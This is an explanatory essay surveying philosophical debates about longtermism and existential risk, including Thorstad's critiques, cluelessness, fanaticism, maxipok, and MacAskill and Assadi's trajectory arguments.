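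Keeping the risk low may be harder than reducing it once. Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed "existential risk budget". For example, if the risk were 1% this century and halved every century, the total would never exceed 2%. But no generation can punish its descendants for exceeding their share, and each would suffer only a small part of the loss from extinction.

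Another possibility is that growing wealth will pay for protection. Thorstad discusses a 2020 model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the risk depends on how much a society consumes (*C*) and how much safety it produces (*H*):

risk = *δC*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

The other letters are constants. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, the risk halves when consumption doubles and safety quadruples. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense for them to move workers and researchers into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero.

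Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main doubts. First, the greatest dangers seem to come from new technology rather than consumption, and protective technology can be dangerous too. Ord himself worries that someone could use a system for deflecting asteroids to direct one at the Earth. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather leave the expense to others, and politicians have little reason to think beyond the next election. Both doubts are reasonable. Aschenbrenner's model shows only that a rich society could make itself safe.

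The remaining hope is a stable order that relies on AI, in which a superintelligent system, or a government that controlled one, might be able to prevent every later catastrophe. *High Risk, Low Reward* leaves this argument aside in a note because it raises too many separate questions. This is a serious gap, since AI might end the danger and Ord attributes more than half of the present risk to AI.

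Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, makes the case by distinguishing two sorts of risk. The risk of nuclear war continues as long as countries have the weapons, but the risk from building the first superintelligent AI may come only once. Rendall thinks there is a 5% or 10% chance that a benign AI, space settlement or something unforeseen will secure our long-term survival. If later risk has a 5% chance of falling to 0.01% and otherwise stays at 20%, removing this century's risk gains about 100*v*.

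Thorstad replies that the kind of fall in risk matters, because the risk might drop and then rise again from time to time. If it is 0.01% in most later centuries but returns to 20% once every hundred centuries, removing this century's 20% risk gains about 96*v* instead of 2,000*v*. Only permanent safety yields the full gain, and an AI-enabled order powerful enough to provide it could also preserve bad values permanently. Thorstad's models do not cover that possibility, because extinction is the only catastrophe they include.

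Of these reasons, the argument from AI gives the most hope that the time of perils will be short, but there is very little evidence that such an order would be benign or last. A commenter on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asks why people who doubt that anyone can make superintelligent AI safe still rely on it to end the danger. These views are consistent, because someone can believe that AI will probably kill everyone but would keep us safe for a very long time if it did not, though they would still need evidence for the second belief.

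### Three disputed assumptions

Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). A later version appeared in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024). In comments on the EA Forum page for the 2023 version, Ord objects to the word "mistakes". He thinks Thorstad has found debatable assumptions about the future, not errors in the mathematics.

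#### Treating a long future as a single risk

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives for a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point assumes that people could live on Earth for another billion years, which would require humanity to survive ten million more centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so, humanity would have to keep the risk below about 2 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's reduction is larger than it looks.

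Ord replies that there only has to be some chance that the risk will fall this low for other reasons, and that preventing one catastrophe today doesn't have to cause the fall. He points to the nautilus, a sea creature whose lineage has survived for about 500 million years. He suggests that a 1 in a million chance would be enough for Bostrom's calculation, though he thinks the true chance is much higher.

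Ord is right about what the intervention has to achieve, but a 1 in a million chance is too low to support Bostrom's figure. At that chance, the same reduction in this century's risk would be worth about 100 lives, not 100 million. It would be worth about 10 million if the chance were 10%.

#### Ignoring the other risks

In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that a population of 10 billion would live on Earth for a million years, which put 10¹⁶ years of human life at stake. Thorstad points out that people saved from a pandemic could still die in some other catastrophe. He recalculates the cost of saving one year of life, first assuming that the money reduces biological risk in every century, and then assuming that it does so only in this century. The table uses one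 of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk.

| Calculation | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, which ignores other risks | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk falls in every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Biological risk falls only in this century | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life. The original estimate is far below that, but both estimates in the last row are far above it. The spending might still be good value for a government, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

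Ord agrees that if the risk stays high, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls from "overwhelming" to "just large". But he thinks it reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, and adds that even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would give humanity an expected lifespan of more than a million years. Another commenter asks him why it would be more contentious to assume that the risk will stay high. The main disagreement is over whether it will, and comparisons with other species can't settle that because no other species has had nuclear weapons or AI.

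#### Assuming that people will fill the available space

Estimates of the future population often start from how many people a planet or galaxy could support. But fertility has fallen below the replacement rate in most rich countries, and Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If the figure is 25 billion, extinction today would kill or prevent the births of 33 billion people, about four times the number now alive.

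He also revises a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, reducing the risk of extinction does more good than global health spending if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on to the next star, five light years away. The later risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century for the same result.

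Ord thinks that researchers should include permanent population decline among their scenarios, but that including it would not change the expected value much. In the discussion that Mathers started, Ryan Greenblatt argues that groups with high fertility will eventually make up a larger share of the population, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. In his paper, Thorstad answers the first point by noting that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size. He accepts that digital minds might fill the available space more readily than humans, but adds that longtermists might then have to prioritize the safety of digital minds over that of humans.

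### How many zeros can the argument lose?

Many of Thorstad's critics accept that his corrections lower the value of preventing extinction but think it remains very high. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that the corrections might make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable, but that this hardly matters when the calculation starts with 10³⁰ or 10⁵² future lives. He also notes that even a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years might create enormous value.

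Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeros". In an interview quoted in the discussion that Mathers started, he says critics tell him they can accept each correction on its own, and he asks whether they can accept all of them together.

The answer depends on how large the initial estimate is. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, money for AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as money for bednets, so two corrections of a hundredfold each would put bednets ahead. On their main estimate it does 40 trillion times as much good, and would still do 4,000 times as much if that figure were divided by ten billion. But the main estimate depends on people or digital minds living far beyond the Earth for a very long time, so anyone who relies on it has already assumed much of what Thorstad disputes.

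Mathers asked whether any leading longtermist or organisation had published a full reply. Most answers pointed to older work. A commenter called Trammell said that earlier papers had refuted Thorstad's important arguments. However, the example he worked through concerned a different Thorstad paper, about how many decisions longtermism applies to. He added that most of the few people exploring the case for longtermism had moved on to other projects, mainly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

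## Unpredictable effects and tiny probabilities

Even if humanity has a long future, we may be unable to improve it on purpose. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to prevent pandemics. The effects of her gift might fade within a few centuries. They might last, but she might be unable to tell whether they were good or bad overall. Or the gift might do enormous good in expectation only because of outcomes that will almost certainly never happen. These are separate problems, and solving one can make another worse.

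### How well people predict the distant future

The evidence on long-range forecasting is thin and mostly discouraging. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* cites Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic experts, who often did little better than chance. Their accuracy declined towards chance about five years ahead but stayed above it. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead, and forecasts made ten or more years ahead are often too vague to score.

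Some predictions about the distant future are easy. If everyone dies in 2100, there will almost certainly be no humans in 3100. It is hard to predict whether a grant made today will lower the risk of extinction over the next few decades. Someone who hopes to improve the far future by reforming a constitution has a harder task, because she must also predict how long the reform will last.

### Effects that fade

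Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would make it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. To estimate how much more likely, he supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, its chance of surviving them would rise by only one percentage point. The money buys about two trillionths of that labour, so the research raises the chance by

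0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹² = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

This is 1 in 50 trillion, which Tarsney considers almost certainly far too pessimistic.

Even if the research succeeds, later events can cancel its effect. A war might destroy the civilisation it saved. Or another intelligent species might have evolved and replaced humanity anyway. If such events happen at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). The expected value of the research is then

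*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is the 1 in 50 trillion, *v*(*t*) is the yearly value of having a civilisation, and *t* starts a thousand years from now. A "time of perils" that ends before then is therefore compatible with the model.

Tarsney considers two possible futures. In one, people stay on Earth, which supports six billion years of healthy life annually for up to 500 million years. In the other, they also spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once they fill the Milky Way. The table shows the good done by the research as a multiple of the good done by the health programmes.

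| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity stays on Earth, a rate ten times lower makes the benefit last about ten times as long. If value grows with the cube of time, the integral is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so the same change can make the research 10,000 times as valuable.

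With space settlement, the research does more good than the health programmes if the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year (the threshold of 1.3% per century that Thorstad revised). Without settlement, the rate must be below about 1 in 83 million a year. Tarsney thinks the true rate is plausibly below the first threshold, but that the second is extremely demanding. But the result without settlement depends heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the Earth produced 100 times as much value as today, the research would do more good at any rate below 0.6% a year.

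The rate also depends on what we try to change. A later government can repeal a good law, or might have passed it anyway, so Tarsney suspects that the effects of most reforms fade faster than those of preventing extinction. Lock-in would be an exception, because it could preserve values or institutions for as long as civilisation lasts.

We don't know which row of the table is right, and averaging over the possibilities favours the research. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is 1 in a million or lower. This scenario has a probability of one in a million, but the research would be 47 million times as valuable as the health programmes in it, which makes the research 47 times as valuable in expectation. Fading is therefore no longer a problem for someone who maximises expected value, but nearly all of the advantage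 comes from a very unlikely future.

### How many decisions are affected?

Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that long-term benefits outweigh short-term ones in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. In a summary of the paper, Harris lists three reasons: our actions may have no persistent effects, we may be unable to predict the effects that do persist, and we may struggle to recognise the options that would help most. A city choosing where to build a library probably faces all three problems.

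These limits are a serious problem for expansive longtermism, the view that the far future determines the best option in nearly every decision. They are a much smaller problem for *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which concerns only the most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill also don't need to find the best option, only one that does more expected good than bednets.

### When we cannot tell good effects from bad

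In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a century before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Nearly everything we do could have consequences like this, so Lenman doubts that we can judge actions by their overall consequences.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees that we can't know which action will turn out best. Even trivial acts can change who is born later, so their effects do not die away. The good and bad effects do not neatly cancel out either. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will typically be about 100 away from zero. With a million such effects, it will be about 1,000 away.

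The effects can still cancel in expectation, because any story in which sparing the woman leads to a tyrant is matched by an equally plausible one in which killing her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because it gives us no reason to favour either action.

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which two possibilities are equally probable if we have no more evidence for one than for the other. This principle can contradict itself. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, we get a 50% chance of red by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a 10% chance by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. We rightly use a narrower version when we give a coin we know nothing about a 50% chance of landing heads. Nobody has stated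 exactly where the narrower version applies, but the bandit's case seems a good candidate because the two stories match so closely.

#### A life-saving gift

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is distributing bednets. Saving children may increase the population, though it may also lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population might produce more scientists who can protect humanity, or it might put more strain on resources and increase the risk of war. These arguments don't come in matching pairs, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

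Suppose that $1 million spent on bednets saves 250 children and also changes the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 billion, but we don't know in which direction. If there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, the change is worth 1,000 lives gained or lost. If *q* is the probability that the gift lowers the risk, the expected number of lives saved is

250 + 1,000*q* − 1,000(1 − *q*) = 2,000*q* − 750

This is positive only if *q* is above 37.5%. A donor who puts *q* at 40% should therefore give, and one who puts it at 35% should not, but neither could easily defend her estimate against the other's.

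The orthodox answer is that the donor should settle on her best estimate and act on it. The alternative is to use imprecise probabilities. If the evidence doesn't favour any number between 30% and 70%, she should represent her opinion by the whole range rather than pretend to know more than she does. The gift would then save anywhere from −150 to 650 lives in expectation. What she should do depends on the rule she adopts, and Greaves considers three:

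- She may choose any option unless an alternative is better at every probability in the range. She may then either give or keep her money.
- She may choose an option only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range. Neither option is then permissible, although she has to choose one.
- If the probabilities in the range disagree about what is best, it is indeterminate which options are permissible.

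Greaves thinks the last rule best explains why donors feel uneasy, but she is unsure how much the unease matters. Decisions about whether to have children, go to war or give up caffeine have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed.

#### Does this undermine longtermism?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that funding AI safety research differs from sparing a stranger on a whim because the donor is trying to make AI safer. They think it overly pessimistic to insist that she is as likely to do harm as good. They also doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities would include one on which AI safety spending saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than of their claim about precise probabilities. On their approach, the donor should fund the work, or else pay for more research or save the money until the best option is clearer.

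This reply is stronger against simple cluelessness than against the complex kind. Safety research might make AI systems more useful and so lead companies to deploy them sooner. If a donor's range of probabilities includes some on which the research does net harm, funding it may be permissible, but it is not clearly better than buying bednets. The size of the future doesn't strengthen the case for funding, because a larger future makes the possible harm larger too.

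We may also be missing something important. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages who try to help by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, because the benefits of science have never occurred to them. Greaves and MacAskill suggest including "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" among the possible outcomes and then doing what seems best. That may be the rational policy, but it would not have stopped the medieval longtermists from doing harm. The example is a good reason to prefer actions that later generations can reverse.

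A related worry is that people often prefer gambles with known odds, and the benefits of bednets are much better known than those of AI research. For example, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational, and that an altruist who has it should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out rather than in how much she contributed. The risk of extinction is already highly uncertain, and they see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness would make it more uncertain.

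### Fanaticism

Suppose we can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁸ = 1 million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. If we take it, though, the 1,000 people will almost certainly die without anyone else being saved. Greaves and MacAskill, who use this example, call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

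A theory is fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough value to a certain modest good. It is easy to call this absurd, but hard to avoid it. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2024). Imagine that a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise nothing. This seems a good trade. He then offers to multiply the years by ten again in return for another 0.1% cut in her chance of getting them, and so on. After 50,000 trades, her chance of living through the night is

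0.999^50,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻²²

She could accept every trade, which is reckless. She could refuse at some point, but then she must hold that some slight cut in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or she could say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

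Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his arguments is that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient India. They may even have to reject a gamble that they know they would accept once they learned about ancient India, whatever they learned. This doesn't make the original gamble any more attractive, but it shows that fanaticism's opponents must give up other plausible claims along with its odd verdict about that gamble.

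#### Three ways to avoid it

We could put an upper limit on value. Suppose the most valuable possible future is worth 1, and every 10 billion good lives closes half of the remaining gap. A guaranteed 100 billion good lives is then worth 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.99902. A 99.9% chance of 10³⁰ good lives is worth at most 0.999, so we should prefer the 100 billion. Most people who dislike long shots would find it strange to reject an almost certain gain of that size.

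Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, but any threshold seems arbitrary. Small risks also add up. If eight billion people each ignored a 1 in 2 million chance of killing someone, about 4,000 people would die. Tarsney considers a more careful method that discards the best and worst outcomes of each option up to some total probability. He uses it to measure how far a decision depends on very unlikely outcomes, not as a rule for making the decision. In his comparison of pandemic research with health programmes, discarding outcomes with a total probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to reverse the ranking on pessimistic assumptions, while on optimistic ones it might take 10⁻⁸ or more.

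Tarsney prefers a third approach, which starts from how uncertain we are about the total value of the world. If that uncertainty is great enough, adding a small chance of a huge gain can make the world at least as likely to exceed any given level of value, and more likely to exceed some levels. Even an opponent of fanaticism should then take the gamble. Tarsney thinks this argument probably requires us to prioritise reducing existential risk when doing so maximises expected value, but he regards the case as borderline.

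### Could caution favour extinction?

Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism, because the measures they recommend are meant to prevent catastrophes. But in "Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction" (2022), Richard Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse supporter of the total view might have to hasten extinction, since survival also makes possible a long and miserable future, which may be worse. He presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice.

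Pettigrew uses a theory developed by Lara Buchak, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 70% chance of a happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a miserable one worth −100. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 70 − 30 = 40. On Buchak's theory, we start with the worst outcome and add the possible improvement of 200, weighted by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, survival is worth

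−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

This is slightly worse than extinction. Pettigrew also argues that morality requires us to be risk-averse when we choose for others, so longtermists can't simply say they don't mind risk.

One reply is that extinction is better in this example only if the chance of misery is above about 29%. If it is 10%, survival is worth 62. A second reply is that a cautious person would do much better to make the miserable future less likely than to choose extinction. Raising the chance of a happy future from 70% to 80% would increase the value of survival from −2 to 28, whereas extinction is worth 0. Most people would add that we must not kill everyone even if extinction had the higher value. But someone whose only choice is whether to fund a defence against extinction can't make the miserable future less likely, so Pettigrew's challenge does weaken the case for preventing extinction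 if a terrible future is likely enough.

### Which proposals rely on tiny probabilities?

The following chances that spending will prevent a catastrophe come from Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, except for the last, which is Tarsney's.

| Spending | Chance of preventing the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 |
| $250 billion on health systems, to prevent pandemics | 1 in 2.2 million |
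| $10,000 on AI safety | 1 in 10 billion |
| $1.2 billion on finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 300 billion |
| $1 million on pandemic research | 1 in 50 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, yet nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. A government that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a greater than one in a million chance of making a difference. They are less confident about individuals, whose chances are far smaller.

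But an individual's chance of making a difference can be small for different reasons. If AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as Ord estimated, then a $10,000 donation makes little difference mainly because it is a small share of what is needed. If everyone refused to contribute because each gift was too small to matter, the 10% risk would remain. With large asteroids, the risk itself is tiny. The chance that one more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has only a 1% chance of causing extinction. Even a perfect defence paid for by the whole world would therefore have only a 1 in 15 billion chance of preventing extinction this century.

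Tiny probabilities can also enter through assumptions about the size of the future. Preventing a 10% risk is worthwhile even if humanity never leaves the Earth. Tarsney's grant, however, may do more good than health programmes only if people settle space and then stay safe for a very long time. Someone who refuses to bet on tiny probabilities therefore has a reason to reject the grant, if Tarsney is right about how little it achieves, but not to withhold their share of an effort that could substantially reduce a 10% risk.

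## Whether to aim at survival or at a better future

A donor who can make extinction less likely may also be able to improve life for later generations. She could pay for defences against engineered viruses, or campaign for rules that stop any government from using AI to stay in power forever. Many longtermists have assumed that she should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophes because the losses would be so large and lasting, but this does not follow if smaller improvements could last just as long.

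### Maxipok

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He described it as a rule of thumb at best, since people have moral aims other than preventing such catastrophes. It applies only when we act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, so it does not require a mother to neglect her children. He recommended it because he thought unrestricted altruism was too scarce to waste on projects that feel good but achieve little.

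Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never remove every existential risk, so the worst case is always that humanity is about to die out. Following maximin would therefore mean doing whatever is best if extinction is imminent, and Bostrom's example is partying. Under maxipok, we would instead try to make extinction less likely.

Bostrom also argues that we should keep humanity's options open, because we may be badly confused about what is valuable. On this argument, we need to make sure that later people can find out what the best future looks like and act on what they learn, but we don't need to know it ourselves. He thinks they will need better knowledge and judgement, a greater ability to coordinate, more technology and resources, and values that have not been corrupted along the way. An existential catastrophe would prevent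 all of this.

Because of its condition about values, Bostrom's argument for keeping options open is a reason to care about some losses that maxipok ignores. If our descendants' values became thoroughly corrupt, he could count the result as an existential catastrophe. But if their values became slightly worse and stayed that way for a billion years, the loss might be enormous without being drastic enough to count as one.

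### Ways to change a trajectory

Nick Beckstead made a similar point in 2013. He agreed that humanity's long-term potential matters most, but denied that preventing existential catastrophes must be the best way to protect it. Extinction would be a far greater loss than a slight decline in social norms, but an extra dollar does not always do more good when spent on the larger problem. If humanity is likely to survive, making the whole future one millionth better is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million.

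Beckstead argued that some features of a society depend on early accidents and are hard to change later. The US Constitution could easily have been a different document, and its form has shaped American government ever since, whereas someone else would soon have invented the light bulb if Thomas Edison had not. Beckstead called any lasting shift of this kind a trajectory change, and included the prevention of existential catastrophes. The EA Forum post *past and future trajectory changes* uses the term only for improvements that come about in ways other than preventing such catastrophes, which usefully separates the aim of survival from the aim of a better future.

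Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of civilisation at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, provided that we can add up value over time. He describes four simple ways to change the curve:

- An advancement shifts it earlier, so that every stage of progress arrives, say, a year sooner.
- A speed-up compresses it, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101.
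- A gain raises it by a fixed amount, as saving a species might if the species has value for as long as it exists.
- An enhancement raises it by a fixed percentage, as better values might if they guided civilisation permanently.

Advancements and speed-ups also depend on what ends humanity. If the Sun does, faster progress leaves the date unchanged. If a dangerous invention does, faster progress brings the date forward. Suppose that humanity will last another million years, and that civilisation is worth 1 per year today, 8 per year on average and 10 per year at the end. Ord's formulas then give these results:

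| Change | Value added if the end date is fixed | Value added if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
| Progress arrives one year earlier | 9 | −1 |
| Progress is 1% faster | About 20,000 | About −79,000 |
| Value rises by 0.01 every year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Value rises by 1% every year | 80,000 | 80,000 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces one year at today's level with one year at the final level. If advancing progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity only loses a year.

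Preventing extinction is most like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, as a 1.25% enhancement would. But Ord thinks work on existential risk has an important advantage, because extinction is irreversible, whereas someone else would probably have made most improvements later anyway. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first probably only made progress happen earlier. Enhancements can most easily make a lasting difference when values or institutions are about to become permanent.

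### A safer world that is worse

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that following maxipok can do harm. In their example, small terrorist groups will be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But that government would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times.

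To assess such cases, they split the effect of an action *x* into two parts:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript *b* stands for a baseline in which we waste our time or money. The first part is the existential impact of the action, and the second is its trajectory impact. If a future without the world government is worth 1, then forming one has the following effects:

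- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Total: −0.04

Following maxipok means choosing the government, even though this makes the future worse in expectation. The government would be the better choice only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. How long humanity lasts makes no difference, because a longer future multiplies the benefit of reducing the risk and the loss from a worse future equally.

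The sum doesn't treat people alive today as a separate concern. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among them, so someone with a person-affecting view might still prefer the world government. But maxipok is a rule for people who care equally about all generations, and by their standard it clearly fails in this example.

MacAskill and Assadi also state a more precise claim to test, since a single exception would not discredit a rule of thumb. They claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For instance, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

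Suppose we can fund either a vaccine programme or a campaign for better institutions. The programme adds 0.010 to expected value, all of it by making survival more likely. The campaign adds 0.012, of which 0.002 comes from making survival more likely and 0.010 from improving the future. The campaign is better overall, but its existential impact is only a fifth of the programme's. If real choices are like this, the precise claim is false.

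### Are futures all or nothing?

In reply to Beckstead's objection, Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a claim they call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do could produce anything in between. If this is true, and differences within each group are small, we can do much good only by making a future in the high-value group more likely.

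Dichotomy seems implausible at first, because a dictator who could never lose power might create a paradise, a hell or anything in between, depending on what he wanted. MacAskill and Assadi consider three ways to defend Dichotomy.

#### Good societies might converge

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. A society that achieved 1% of what was possible might then inevitably reach 90%, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough.

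One reason to expect this is that the more people spend on themselves, the less they gain from each extra dollar. Suppose that when a woman has spent *x* dollars on herself, the next dollar is worth 1,000/*x* to her, while a dollar spent on doing good is always worth 1. She will stop spending on herself at $1,000. If she has $2,000, half of it goes to doing good, and if she has $1 billion, 99.9999% does. In a very rich future, even people with a weak wish to do good might devote nearly everything to it.

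But some selfish wishes have no natural limit. One person might want to live as long as possible, and another might want to collect as many galaxies as possible. If many people each want to be the richest in the world, their combined demand has no limit either. Even generous people may be wrong about what is good and fill the universe with temples to their god. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments so that they could never change his mind. Convergence is possible, but neither wealth nor knowledge guarantees it.

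#### Value might have a ceiling

MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live in freedom and great happiness on a restored Earth and beyond it, with no war and very little suffering. No other future seems to them so good that they would give up this utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If value has a ceiling not far above this utopia, a wide range of surviving civilisations might come close to that ceiling.

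The ceiling on value would have to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving civilisations to reach but well above the present world. The larger difficulty is that there seems to be no similar limit on how bad suffering can get. A hell ten times as large does seem roughly ten times as bad, even if a utopia ten times as large may not seem ten times as good.

A view on which value has a ceiling but no floor could imply that we should hope for extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If the best possible future is worth 1 and filling one star system with suffering is worth −1, filling them all with suffering would be worth −10²². A 1 in 10²² chance of that future would cancel out the value of being certain to get the best one. Futures would also not fall into two groups, because the bad ones could differ enormously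 in value.

#### The best uses of resources might be far better than the rest

Perhaps one use of matter and energy produces vastly more value than any other likely use. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, the best use might be to build whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. MacAskill and Assadi call such an ideal good "valorium". A civilisation that made it would have an excellent future, and every other civilisation would achieve almost nothing by comparison. They say the argument works only if the other positive uses of resources are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much.

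The evidence is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and there are signs that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi also ask you to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that feel neither good nor bad overall. If you prefer the ten years, you presumably don't think the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better than your own best moments.

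They remain undecided, partly because evolution did not design humans to be as happy as possible. They reject the argument that a worthless future is likely because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but cars exist because companies such as General Motors make them.

### Shared resources and uncertain values

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If those who make valorium hold 30% of the resources, the future reaches about 30% of its potential, and at 31% it reaches slightly more. Helping people with better values gain a larger share would then improve the future without preventing an existential catastrophe.

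This works best if there are only a few groups. If 10,000 groups have equal shares and each has an independent 50% chance of using its share well, the proportion used well will almost certainly be between 48% and 52%. The outcome is predictable, and surviving until the division matters more than influencing any one group. But the groups' values would probably not be independent, since they would all inherit ideas from the same civilisation. Improving those ideas before the division could still raise the average.

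MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that we should be uncertain about all these questions. If we average a view in which futures fall into two groups with one in which they are spread out, the result has plenty of futures in the middle. A defender of Dichotomy could reply that the best futures would be worth much more if Dichotomy were true, so that possibility should count for more. But the same reasoning favours ever more extreme theories. A theory on which the best use of resources is 100,000 times better than ordinary uses should count for more than one on which it is 1,000 times better, unless we think the first theory is at least 100 times less likely. Repeating this step leads back to the problem of fanaticism.

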